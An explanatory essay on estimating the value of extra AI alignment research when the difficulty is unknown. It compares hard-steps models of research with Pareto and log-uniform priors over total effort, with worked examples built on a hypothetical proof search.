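# Estimating the value of AI alignment research when the number of hard steps left is unknown

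## What does it mean to model alignment as a problem with an unknown completion time?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Definitions vary. The common one, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but scientists still can't say what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice most of the research deals only with behaviour. Much of the urgency comes from the worry that someone will build a system far more capable than its makers before anybody knows how to align it, and that the harm will be irreversible.

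It is hard to estimate what one more alignment researcher is worth because nobody knows how much work remains. In early 2026 the LessWrong post *How hard a problem is alignment* put the work done so far at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, and guessed that this was 10 to 20 per cent of the job. Together, these ranges imply a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, argues that the difficulty could still be on the scale of the Apollo programme. The LessWrong post puts Apollo, including the rocketry that led up to it, at roughly 3.5 million person-years. The post's effort figures are rough estimates from language models, but the highest total is nearly 200 times the lowest, and only a very large correction would make that gap small.

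The completion time is the time or effort needed to finish the last required piece of alignment work. Modeling it as unknown means assigning a probability to each amount of work that might be needed, then using those probabilities to calculate how much an extra year of research improves the odds of success.

Modeling a task as having an unknown completion time only makes sense for certain kinds of task. The economist Nicholas Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, distinguishes exercises, where the method is clear from the start, from problems, where the solver must first find a method. Giving every child a laptop is a hard exercise, but a competent planner can estimate its cost. Alignment is a problem, and so is finding a mathematical proof, which is a clearer example because much less about it is in dispute.

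### The terms, using a search for a proof

Suppose a few mathematicians are trying to prove a conjecture, and a foundation will pay one million dollars for a proof if it arrives before a fixed date.

Their *effort* is the total research they have put in, counted in researcher-years, so three people working for two years make six. The *difficulty* is the total effort needed to find the proof, which they don't know in advance. The *deadline* is the foundation's date, and a proof that comes later earns nothing. Half a proof also earns nothing, so this is an *all-or-nothing problem*, meaning that only a complete solution has value.

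Before starting, the group assigns a probability to each level of difficulty. These probabilities are its *prior*. After ten researcher-years without a proof, it revises them to get its *posterior*. The numbers are invented, and within each of the first four bands, all researcher-years are equally likely.

| Difficulty in researcher-years | Prior | Posterior after 10 without a proof |
|---|---|---|
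| 0 to 10 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 to 20 | 20% | 29% |
| 20 to 30 | 10% | 14% |
| 30 to 40 | 10% | 14% |
| More than 40, or no proof exists | 30% | 43% |

Ten researcher-years without success rule out the first band, leaving 70 per cent of the probability. The group then divides each remaining figure by 0.7 so that the column again adds up to 100, apart from rounding.

The *hazard rate* is the chance of success in the next small unit of effort, given no success so far. At the start it is 3 per cent per researcher-year, because 30 per cent of the probability is spread evenly over the first ten researcher-years. After twenty researcher-years without a proof it is 2 per cent, because one percentage point of the remaining 50 falls in the next researcher-year.

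The *marginal chance* is the increase in the probability of success by the deadline from one more unit of effort. Suppose the group will complete 20 researcher-years of work before the foundation's date, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. If a newcomer adds one researcher-year, the total rises to 21, and the extra year makes a difference only if the difficulty lies between 20 and 21. Under the prior, the chance of that is 1 per cent.

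That is lower than both the hazard rate on the day the newcomer starts and the newcomer's own chance of finding the proof, which is about 2.4 per cent if everybody is equally good and the newcomer's year runs alongside the others' work. In most cases where the newcomer finds the proof first, a colleague would otherwise have found it before the deadline. A researcher who judges the value of joining by their own chance of finding the proof will therefore tend to overestimate it, at least on the assumptions so far.

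### The recipe

With those terms in place the basic calculation takes one line. The expected value of some extra effort equals the value of a solution multiplied by the marginal chance that the effort produces it in time:

EV = V × [P(E + e) − P(E)]

Here V is the value of a solution, E is the effort everyone else will put in before the deadline, e is the extra effort, and P(x) is the probability that the difficulty is at most x. For the newcomer, this gives $1 million × 1%, or $10,000.

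The formula implies that discouraging results can raise the value of help. Suppose the group has already spent ten researcher-years without success and still plans to reach twenty. Its chance of finding the proof in time has dropped from 50 per cent to 29. But the newcomer's year is now worth more, about 14,300 dollars, because the failure rules out only the cases in which ten researcher-years would have been enough, and the extra year was not needed in those cases.

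An earlier deadline can have the same effect. If the group will manage only ten researcher-years in all, the eleventh is worth 20,000 dollars as seen from the start, twice the value of the twenty-first. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied this point to AI safety. He compared scenarios where general-purpose AI arrives within twenty years with scenarios where it takes twenty to seventy. He valued work on each by multiplying the probability of facing that scenario by the chance that a marginal unit of work solves the problem in it. Less research can be done in total in the early scenarios, so each unit is more likely to solve the problem, and this can make up for those scenarios being less likely.

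Most research has no deadline after which its results suddenly lose their value. A malaria vaccine is useful whenever it comes, and extra work on it mostly brings the benefits forward. In a December 2014 essay on the cost-effectiveness of such problems, Cotton-Barratt treated this as the normal case and set aside one-off needs, such as breaking a cypher to read a single message, because they called for a simpler model. Alignment with a deadline is closer to these one-off needs.

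The formula does not provide a value for P. Its result is proportional to the marginal chance, so a tenfold error in that chance produces a tenfold error in the estimated value of a researcher. When V is as large as the value of preventing a global catastrophe, even a minute marginal chance gives a large product, so it matters a great deal whether the estimate of that chance has any basis.

### Two families of model

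People have mostly got P in one of two ways.

One way is to model alignment as a chain of *hard steps*. A solution needs several separate advances, each of which depends on a lucky insight, and a step is hard if its expected waiting time is long compared with the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) uses this definition for biological steps. Because the insights come by chance, even someone who knew exactly how many steps there were and how often each insight tends to come couldn't say when the last one would arrive.

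The second way is to treat alignment as a single problem of unknown difficulty. The problem is solved once total effort reaches some threshold, but nobody knows what that threshold is, even to the nearest factor of ten. The uncertainty is ignorance about a fixed quantity, and P comes from a prior over its possible values.

The choice of model affects what a funder should do. With two hard steps and a small chance of finishing, doubling the time available roughly doubles the chance of each step, so it roughly quadruples the chance of completing both. The *elasticity*, or the percentage change in the chance of success for a 1 per cent change in effort, is about 2 for the two-step chain and 0.4 for the mathematicians at twenty researcher-years. If every researcher adds equally to the rate of insights, adding people to the chain has the same effect as adding time, and each recruit makes the next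 one more valuable while success remains unlikely. In the second family, the chance of success added by each extra unit of effort falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total effort. A funder who believes in the chain therefore has a reason to concentrate people on one problem, while one who believes in a single unknown difficulty has a reason to look for problems that few people have worked on.

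Both families involve a power law, but the two laws have almost nothing in common. In a chain of hard steps, the chance of *success* grows as a power of the time available, and the exponent is the number of steps. This early-time power law holds only while the chance is small. In the other family, a power law often describes the chance of *continued failure*. The probability that the difficulty exceeds x then falls as x to some negative power, as in a Pareto distribution. The exponent of this power-law tail measures how quickly very great difficulties become improbable, not the number of steps.

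With an exponent of 2 in both cases, doubling the time in the chain raises a 1 per cent chance of success to about 4 per cent. In the tail, a field that has not yet succeeded has a 75 per cent chance of solving the problem by the time it has doubled its total effort. So a claim that alignment "follows a power law" is not very informative unless the speaker specifies which one.

Both families began outside alignment research. Brandon Carter used the chain in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983) to ask how likely intelligent life is to evolve before its star burns out. Hanson, Martin and colleagues point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that cancer researchers had been using the same mathematics since 1953. The single unknown difficulty entered the AI debate when Fallenstein and Mennen, in *Predicting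 AGI* (2013), proposed a Pareto distribution for the wait until researchers have a clear path to artificial general intelligence. A year later, Cotton-Barratt extended the idea to hard problems in general in the essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Its opening examples include fusion reactors, the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values, which is at least closely related to alignment.

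### What the recipe takes for granted

The proof example was easy partly because everyone would recognise a proof. In the table, ten fruitless researcher-years rule out the lowest band only if the group would have recognised success. Alignment researchers may not be able to recognise it. The post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that developers can't reliably tell whether their methods are working, and that a technique that passes every test on one model may fail on a more capable successor. If so, the field could stop work because it wrongly believes it has found a solution, and the formula doesn't account for this.

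*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, so safety requires continuous adaptation. If that is right, there is no completion time to estimate. A modeller can still define one for a narrower target. *How hard a problem is alignment*, for instance, counts the work needed to get past most of the gravest risks from early superintelligent systems, to the point where people could trust such a system to learn human values. That work has an end point, though somebody still has to recognise it. V must then be smaller too, because it can no longer include the value of everything that comes afterwards.

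The all-or-nothing assumption is also questionable. *How hard a problem is alignment* predicts that alignment will resemble air safety or nuclear safety, where engineers add layers of precautions until the result is safe enough and no single discovery is decisive. Partial work would then provide partial safety. The recipe can account for this by replacing V times the marginal chance with the expected reduction in harm. The chain of hard steps is harder to adapt, because its steep returns depend on the premise that every step is indispensable.

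Carter's deadline was the lifetime of the Sun, which biology does not affect. The AI deadline is a guess (the same author uses 5 to 20 years), but one can handle the uncertainty by averaging the marginal chance over the possible dates. It is harder to account for people's ability to move the deadline. A government could delay the most capable systems, and some alignment research makes AI products more useful and may speed up their development. The one-line formula leaves out the effect of shifting the deadline, which could raise or lower the value of a researcher's work.

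Finally, the effort has to count toward the solution. Adding up researcher-years treats them as interchangeable. Cotton-Barratt concedes that they aren't but defends the simplification as reasonable. The 2015 paper partly corrects for this by weighting work according to its relevance, arguing that people working long before a technology exists have to guess what it will look like. Some people think much of the existing work should be discounted drastically. They compare alignment to P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, and suspect that much of the work to date has been preliminary exploration at best. On their view, the field's thousands of person-years might amount to very little relevant effort. Some work also needs *serial time*, calendar time that extra people can't shorten, as when one experiment has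 to finish before anybody can design the next.

The formula also assumes that everyone else's effort stays fixed at E when the newcomer arrives. Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption about funding and warns that it can fail. New work may attract others by showing that an area is worthwhile, or it may lead them to put their resources elsewhere. The formula therefore underestimates the value of a newcomer who draws in two more researchers, and overestimates the value of one who takes a post that an equally good candidate would have filled, since that newcomer adds nothing to E.

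## How does the chance of success depend on effort when the number of hard steps is known?

Suppose the mathematicians learn that their proof needs exactly n new ideas. They don't know what the ideas are, but they know how often people like them have ideas of that sort. They can then calculate P, the chance of finishing before the foundation's deadline, for which the recipe gave no value.

### From one idea to several

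In the simplest case, success requires one idea. N researchers work for T years, and each finds ideas at a constant rate of λ per year. The group can then expect to find x = λ × N × T ideas by the deadline if it keeps finding them at that rate. If the period is divided into m short slices, the chance of success in each slice is about x/m. The group fails only if it fails in every slice, which has a chance of about (1 − x/m)^m. This approaches e^(−x) as the slices get shorter, where e is about 2.718, so the chance of success is 1 − e^(−x).

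A wait of this kind follows an *exponential distribution*, so its hazard rate is constant. A group that has failed for nine years has the same chance of success in the tenth year as it had in the first. This assumption is odd for research, because people usually learn from failed attempts. It is more reasonable for an insight that might come tomorrow or in thirty years.

If the proof needs n ideas in sequence, the completion time is the sum of n exponential waits, and it follows an *Erlang distribution*. The quickest way to the formula is to count ideas instead of adding up waits. The chance that exactly j ideas arrive by the deadline is e^(−x) × x^j / j!, where j! means 1 × 2 × … × j. The group fails if it gets anything from 0 to n − 1 ideas, so its chance of success is

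P = 1 − e^(−x) × [1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

When x is small, the chance of success is close to x^n/n!, which is the early-time power law. For two ideas and x = 0.1, the exact chance is 0.47 per cent and the approximation gives 0.50 per cent. Doubling the effort from there multiplies the exact chance by 3.7, compared with 4 under the power law. The approximation fails at x = 1, where it gives 50 per cent and the exact chance is 26 per cent.

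The steps needn't be equally hard. If their mean waiting times are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the chance of success is roughly Tⁿ / (n! · a₁a₂⋯aₙ). Making one step ten times harder cuts this chance to a tenth but doesn't change the exponent, which depends only on the number of hard steps.

The n! comes from the assumption that the steps have to happen in order. In 1983, Carter used a simpler formula, (1 − e^(−λt))^n, which treats the steps as independent events that can all be under way at once. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that in evolution one step can often occur only after another, so Carter's formula overstates the chance of success. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, treats the difference as a constant factor of order one. But with five steps and a small chance of success, the factor is 120, because five independent events can happen in 120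 equally likely orders and only one is the required order.

Whether the steps must come in order matters less for research than for evolution. Eyes and wings can evolve at the same time without slowing each other, but a mathematician who works on one idea has less time for the others. If the ideas are equally difficult, and people move to the remaining ones whenever somebody finds one, ideas are found at a constant overall rate, so the Erlang formula holds whether or not they have to come in order.

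### Easy steps, delays and single chances

Whether a step counts as hard depends on the time available. Carter's example is throwing two sixes in a row with one die, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen, when the chance is about 24 per cent.

Real projects also include parts other than hard steps, and Hanson and colleagues show how to add several of these while keeping the power law. Easy steps and fixed delays use up part of the window. If a project has ten years, three hard steps and an experiment that takes two years regardless of effort, only eight years remain for the hard steps. The experiment therefore multiplies the chance of success by 0.8³, or about one half.

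A *try-once* step succeeds or fails immediately, and failure is permanent. In alignment, the first use of a system that people couldn't switch off afterwards might be a try-once step. If it has a 50 per cent chance of going well, it halves the overall chance of success. It doesn't change the exponent, so extra effort on the hard steps still raises the overall chance by the same percentage.

Hanson and colleagues also allow a single step to count as more than one. They imagine a species that needs a suitable eye, hand and leg at the same time, with the range of available designs for each growing steadily over time. The chance of getting the combination then rises as the cube of the time, so this single event adds three to the exponent. A research breakthrough that needs one ingredient from each of three fields might behave the same way. The n in the formula can therefore be larger than the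 number of milestones a historian would list.

Cancer research shows how hard it is to estimate n from data. For many cancers, the rate of new cases rises as roughly the sixth power of age. If a cell needs k rare changes to become cancerous, the rate should rise as age to the power k − 1, which suggests seven changes. But Yasui and Liu (2025), in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, fitted a model in which people differ in their propensity to cancer and each person's risk eventually levels off. For pancreatic cancer in women, the model fit about equally well with seven, ten or thirteen changes.

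A good fit may not even show that there are steps. Researchers had explained amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the motor neurons, by a chain of about six steps because a power law fitted its age curve well. In *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Foffani, Urso and colleagues (2026) found that an exponential curve fitted better in three large data sets, and a chain of hard steps can't produce an exponential curve. They had thousands of cases, but alignment is a single case that hasn't finished yet, so a figure for n would have to come from understanding the problem itself.

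Foffani and colleagues also list the assumptions behind the chain model, including that a completed step never has to be repeated. This assumption may not hold for alignment, because a technique could stop working on more capable models, and the field would then have to repeat that step.

### Ten ideas and ten researchers

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, applied the Erlang distribution to research teams in the blog post *Adding cooks to the broth*. He supposes that a goal such as building AI needs k key ideas, and that each of N equally good researchers produces them at a constant rate. For a given k, the chance of success depends only on x, as in the formula above.

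In Sandberg's main example, the goal needs ten ideas within ten years, and each researcher has an average of 0.09 ideas a year, or 0.9 over the whole period. He reports that ten researchers have only about a 40 per cent chance of success. The other figures here come from the same formula.

| Researchers | Ideas expected in ten years | Chance of success | Percentage points added by the last researcher |
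|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 in 24 million | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.002% | 0.002 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 11.7 |
| 11 | 9.9 | 53% | 11.7 |
| 20 | 18 | 98.5% | 0.9 |

The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as the team grows, because an extra idea makes a difference only if the team would otherwise have finished exactly one short. A lone researcher will almost certainly finish at least seven ideas short, so one more would not help. Ten researchers have a 13 per cent chance of finishing with exactly nine of the ten ideas needed. For twenty researchers that chance is below 1 per cent, since they will nearly always have more than enough. Each extra person therefore adds more than the last while success is unlikely, and less than the last once it is likely.

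Returns to effort switch from increasing to diminishing when the team's expected number of ideas reaches n − 1. At that point, the chance of success is 41 per cent if ten ideas are needed, 37 per cent if five are needed and 26 per cent if two are needed. If only one idea is needed, returns diminish from the start, and each researcher adds less than the one before.

Sandberg concludes that extra people make a long shot "roughly exponentially more likely to succeed", though he notes that the curve isn't quite exponential. It is some way from exponential, because exponential growth would multiply the chance by the same factor with each added researcher, but here the second multiplies it by about 460 and the tenth by only 1.4.

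With ten researchers, the steps are also no longer hard, because the team waits 1.1 years on average for each idea and has ten years to work. The project's success is still uncertain because it needs ten ideas, which together take eleven years on average. Nobody could have sped up the hard steps in evolution on the early Earth, but a funder can sometimes turn hard research steps into easy ones by hiring, if the model is right about what people contribute.

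Sandberg notes that the calculation assumes the ideas are independent and ignores the cost of coordinating a large team. In practice, a third idea may become possible only after somebody has had the first or the second, or only after both, and a discovery or a growing bureaucracy may change the rate at which ideas come. More realistic networks of ideas quickly become impossible to solve on paper, although a computer can simulate them. He guesses that the main lesson still holds as long as the probabilities and the correlations between ideas are small. He advises adding people when a team is unlikely to succeed, and thinking about how to manage them better when its chances are already good.

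Increasing returns are a reason to hire only if enough other people will also work on the problem. In the table, ten researchers add about four percentage points each on average, but the first five together add less than two points. A funder who can afford only two people for a ten-idea problem therefore gains almost nothing if nobody else works on it, even if the curve gets steep later.

### High elasticity, low value

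In the power-law region, the elasticity is close to n. If a solution needs five hard steps, 1 per cent more effort raises the chance of success by nearly 5 per cent. That increase is relative to the existing chance, which may be tiny, so a high elasticity does not necessarily make work on a problem with many steps especially valuable.

We can compare problems with different numbers of steps by setting x = 1, which means the field expects to produce one idea by the deadline. A 10 per cent increase in effort then raises x to 1.1.

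| Steps needed | Chance at x = 1 | Chance at x = 1.1 | Increase relative to the original chance | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 67% | 5.5% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 26% | 30% | 14% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 24% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.37% | 0.54% | 49% | 0.18 |

The five-step problem has by far the highest elasticity but also by far the smallest gain. For a prize of one million dollars, the extra effort is worth about $37,000 on the two-step problem and $1,800 on the five-step one. The marginal chance is the elasticity multiplied by the chance of success and divided by the effort. In this example, going from two steps to five triples the elasticity but divides the chance of success by 72.

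Elasticity is more informative when the chance of success is estimated independently of the number of steps. Suppose a funder already believes that the field has a 1 per cent chance. If two steps remain, 10 per cent more effort raises this to about 1.2 per cent, and if five remain, to about 1.45 per cent. Extra work is therefore more valuable when more steps remain, provided the chance of success is held fixed. The result is reversed if the rate of ideas is held fixed instead, so anyone who argues from the number of steps has to say which they are holding fixed.

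### When the steps happen, given success

Carter wanted to know when intelligent life should appear on the rare planets where it appears at all. Under the power law, the chance of finishing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. Among the cases that finish within a window of length T, the share that have finished by t is therefore (t/T)^n, and the average finishing time is n/(n+1) of the way through the window. That is halfway with one hard step and five-sixths of the way with five.

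The steps are also evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) illustrates this with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and the chance of opening all five within the hour is about one in 10,000. When the person succeeds, the first two locks take about as long as usual. The third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, even though the fifth is ten times harder than the fourth. On average, 0.24 hours are left at the end.

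An hour is so short compared with the expected time for a hard lock that the lock is almost equally likely to open at any moment in that hour. A lock with an expected time of 100 hours opens within the hour far less often than one with an expected time of ten, but when it does, its opening times are spread just as evenly. Given success, all the hard steps therefore have the same distribution of times, and so does the time left over. With n hard steps there are n + 1 such intervals, and each takes on average 1/(n+1) of the time that remains after subtracting the easy steps. In Hanson's example the standard deviation of the intervals is nearly as large as their mean, so a real sequence can look irregular.

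The even spacing doesn't depend much on the details of the model. In the blog post *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to steps whose chance of success starts at zero and grows with time, and to branching histories in which any of several processes could happen first. Aldous's paper, *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012), concludes that the model isn't undermined by the objection that evolution could have taken many different paths.

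If evolution had hard steps, which some biologists doubt, the rule can be used to estimate their number, n. In 1983 Carter took the Sun's lifetime of about ten billion years as the window. Humans appeared roughly halfway through, which suggested one or two hard steps. By 2007, climate research had suggested that the Earth would stay habitable for only about another billion years. This shortened the window to six billion years, put the appearance of humans five-sixths of the way through, and raised Carter's estimate to five or six steps, although the record of past evolution had not changed.

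### Why alignment researchers can't use the same shortcut

Carter could assume success because people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution has already produced people, however rare that success was. He compares the situation to a farmer who wants to know whether mice or rats are eating the wheat, and who sets a trap that can catch only mice. The farmer learns almost nothing from catching a mouse, since the trap would have caught one under either theory. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, concludes that life's early appearance on Earth therefore doesn't show that its origin was easy.

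Alignment researchers would exist now even if the field were going to fail, so they can't assume success when they interpret its past. Suppose everyone agreed that the field had taken two hard steps, five years apart. Only if the field will finish all the steps in time does Carter's reasoning imply that the next one should also take about five years, and the researchers want to know whether it will finish in time.

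The fourth of Hanson's locks has an expected time of ten hours, but somebody who has opened three locks in 17 minutes, the average in the successful cases, might expect the fourth to take only another 14. Across all attempts, not just the successful ones, the hour runs out before the fourth lock opens about 97 times in 100. When success isn't guaranteed, harder steps do take longer, and a steady pace so far is no evidence of how hard the next step is. A historian writing after alignment had succeeded, in a world where failure would have left no historians, would be in Carter's position and could use the rule of even spacing.

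The formula for the finishing time can still serve as a forecast if we assume that success comes within the window. If alignment needs three hard steps and the window is twenty years, for example, success comes on average in year fifteen, and only one success in eight comes in the first ten years. A plan that needs a solution by the halfway point, perhaps to leave time for checking it, therefore has about an eighth of the chance of a plan that can use one at the end of the window.

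## What follows if even the scale of the difficulty is unknown?

The Erlang formula requires the number of missing ideas and the rate at which people find them. Suppose the mathematicians know neither, only that they have spent z researcher-years without a proof. For all they can tell, the rest could take a month or a century. Several people have argued that even this much ignorance restricts what P can look like.

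### How ignorance leads to a power law

If the group has no idea of scale, its probabilities shouldn't change when it counts effort in days instead of years. It can compare other amounts of effort only with z, so the chance that the problem is still unsolved at some larger total x can depend only on the ratio x/z. We write that chance as G(x/z).

The same rule has to hold later on, after more failure. To reach 6z without a proof, the group must first reach 2z without one and then triple its effort without one, so G(6) = G(2) × G(3). The same goes for every other pair of ratios, and the only decreasing functions that behave like this are powers:

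P(D > x, given no success by z) = (z/x)^α

This is the Pareto distribution, where D is the difficulty and the positive number α is the *shape parameter*. If the problem has a 70 per cent chance of remaining unsolved after one doubling of effort, it has a 49 per cent chance of remaining unsolved after two.

The argument doesn't determine the shape parameter α, and the results depend heavily on its value. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that if α is 1, the median remaining work always equals the work already done, but the mean is infinite. The mean is also infinite if α is below 1, though in both cases one can still estimate the chance of success by a given date. If α is 2, the mean remaining work equals the work already done.

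A stricter kind of ignorance does fix the exponent, but the total probability is then infinite. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, sets out the physicist E. T. Jaynes's argument that if multiplying every duration by the same factor leaves your beliefs unchanged, the probability density for a duration D must be proportional to 1/D. This gives every doubling the same probability, and there are infinitely many doublings. Ruling out everything below z doesn't help, because infinitely many doublings remain above it. A Pareto distribution with shape 1 needs a prior proportional to 1/D² instead. Caves shows that this prior suits someone who knows that a process is under way and can't identify any time scale in its past or future.

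*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) uses the looser version, in which the prior is some power law. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the shape is hard to derive from first principles and hopes to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), on a similar problem, argues instead that somebody who is truly ignorant should hold a whole family of power laws at once, and that no prediction then follows. A shape of 0.1 gives the next doubling of effort a 7 per cent chance of success and a shape of 3 gives it 88 per cent, and the argument about units gives no reason to prefer either.

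### A forecast for general AI

Fallenstein and Mennen's 2013 forecast was about how long it would take for a clear path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) to appear, not how long it would take to reach AGI itself. *New Paper* (2013), the announcement of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their comparison to predicting when an aircraft will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off.

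They offered three justifications for the Pareto distribution. One was dimensional analysis, which is the kind of reasoning about units given above.

*Stable distributions* are also relevant if a project consists of many parts whose lengths vary enormously. A distribution is stable if adding independent copies of it gives the same shape again, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The normal distribution is the best-known example, and every other stable distribution has a power-law tail with an exponent below 2. The total length of such a project can approach one of these power-law distributions, and the longest part then tends to account for much of the total. Cotton-Barratt makes the related point that, in research, finishing the first few sub-questions may reveal little about the whole, since a single remaining one may contain nearly all the difficulty.

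The last justification was an unknown constant hazard rate. Suppose a field has the same chance k of success every year, but nobody knows k. Ord works through the case where all values of k from zero up to some maximum K are equally likely. The chance of no success by time t is then the average of e^(−kt) over those values, which comes to

(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt), a power-law tail with shape 1. In this model, the estimated hazard rate falls because each year of failure is evidence against the higher values of k, not because the problem gets harder.

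Unlike the argument about units, this one gives a reason for a particular shape. Ord also shows that if the true hazard rate changes over time as t^β, with an unknown multiplier, the tail has shape β + 1. A field that learns steadily from its failures, so that its hazard rate grows in proportion to time, would have a shape of 2. One that tries its best ideas first and then runs short of good ones might have a falling hazard rate and a shape below 1. If people know that k is above some minimum, the power law eventually gives way to an exponential, as it would for a field confident that work of its kind succeeds at least once a century on average.

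Fallenstein and Mennen put the chance that the "taxiing" would begin within thirty years at 13 per cent. If we count from 1956, when AI became a field, this corresponds to a shape parameter α of about one third and a median wait of roughly 400 years. An α of 1 would have given 34 per cent and a median wait of 57 years. Both forecasts use the same history and the same type of curve, and differ only in α.

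They concluded that people should emphasise short-term strategies much more than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median, such as a normal one. With a shape parameter of 1 and 57 years already elapsed, the skewed distribution puts 15 per cent of the probability in the next ten years. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of twenty years puts less than 1 per cent there. For someone valuing alignment research, this conclusion is relevant to estimating the deadline but not how hard alignment would be.

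Later work on AGI kept the framework but dropped the assumption of total ignorance. *Laplace's rule of succession* is the year-by-year version of the unknown constant hazard rate, with every chance of success from 0 to 1 initially equally likely. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applied the rule to the years since 1956 and got a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020. But the rule also implies that AI researchers had a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year, which Davidson considers far too high. Lowering that first-year chance to 1 in 300 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4 per cent.

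Mathematically, the change has the same effect as adding nearly 300 imaginary years of failure before 1956. It puts a scale back into the model, which somebody has to choose by judgement. Davidson argues that such inputs affect the results much more than the choice of distribution, and found that plausible inputs gave results from 1 to 18 per cent.

### The log-uniform box

When Cotton-Barratt extended the model beyond AGI, he also replaced calendar time with resources spent. He treats D as a fixed threshold because he thinks allowing for luck would make little difference. He starts from the Pareto distribution, but people usually know slightly more than it allows. For instance, it always gives a real chance of success in the next minute, while fusion researchers can see that another $100 won't finish the job today. People's full beliefs are too complicated to write down, so he requires only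 that they be unsure of D's order of magnitude. His rough test is that no range from X to 10X should contain more than 30 per cent of the probability.

If you plot such beliefs on a logarithmic scale, you would normally get a broad, smooth hump. He replaces it with a flat-topped box running from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that could plausibly be needed. This is the log-uniform prior. In his illustration the box is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is the share of the box that lies to the left of z:

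P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose the mathematicians think their proof could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. The box then covers four powers of ten, each with a 25 per cent probability.

| Total effort z, in researcher-years | Chance of success by then | Percentage points added by doubling z | Chance from one more researcher-year, seen from the start | The same chance after failing up to z |
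|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 7.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 25% | 7.5 | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 7.5 | 0.011% | 0.022% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 7.5 | 0.0011% | 0.0043% |

Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds 7.5 percentage points, an average of 0.075 for each additional researcher-year. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 also adds 7.5 points, because it takes ten times as many researcher-years and each adds a tenth as much. Returns are logarithmic in this way anywhere inside the box, so every doubling there adds the same amount.

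The width of the box matters less than one might expect. If the group widens it to eight powers of ten, each doubling still adds 3.8 percentage points. Under the 30 per cent test, the box must span a factor of at least about 2,150, so a doubling can add at most 9 percentage points.

The last two columns of the table come from two different formulas. Seen from the start, the chance that one more unit of effort at z makes the difference is about 1/(z ln(y/x)). If the group has already reached z and failed, it can discard everything below z, and the chance rises to

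1 / (z ln(y/z))

For a Pareto distribution, the corresponding figure is α/z. Both figures fall roughly in inverse proportion to z, the effort already spent, and the remaining factor represents how hard the problem looks. Cotton-Barratt suspects that people will find it easier to estimate y, the upper limit on the total effort, than α, since they have some feeling for the most work a problem could take. At 1,000 researcher-years, the mathematicians' upper limit of 100,000 is equivalent to an α of about 0.22.

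That is far from the shape of 1 that a constant hazard rate suggests. A shape of 1 puts 90 per cent of the probability between one and ten times the effort already spent. Anyone who holds that view has a fairly definite idea of the order of magnitude, even though the argument for it started from ignorance.

Under the box, the hazard rate falls until effort reaches about 37 per cent of y, then rises without limit as effort approaches y, because the model assumes that the problem will be solved by then. If a group has spent 90,000 researcher-years without success, the formula gives it excellent odds of succeeding in the next 10,000, but the group would do better to conclude that it had set y too low.

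Cotton-Barratt replies to the objection that $100 can't finish fusion today by saying that the decision depends on what the extra money changes in the end. Suppose the mathematicians have reached 1,000 researcher-years and expect to reach 2,000 by the deadline. An extra researcher-year makes a difference only if D lies just above 2,000, and the calculation in the box gives that a chance of 0.011 per cent, half the current hazard rate. Knowing that there will be no proof this week hardly changes that chance.

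### Where the model breaks down

Anyone who knows a relevant scale has to use it. Caves imagines a visitor who applies the shape-1 rule to a woman on her fiftieth birthday. The visitor would have to give her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Human lifespans have an obvious scale, and Caves concludes that one has to judge case by case whether a scale-free prior is appropriate.

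In one of Cotton-Barratt's two examples of the same problem in research, a project combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of effort. If the mathematicians' box describes the difficulty of the unknown part, the project has no chance of being finished after 1,000 units and a 50 per cent chance after 2,000. The next doubling adds only 12 percentage points, and the gain from later doublings falls toward 7.5. For alignment, the predictable part might be a long programme of tests that any solution would have to pass. An estimate based on logarithmic returns would then be much too high below the minimum effort those tests require and much too low just above it.

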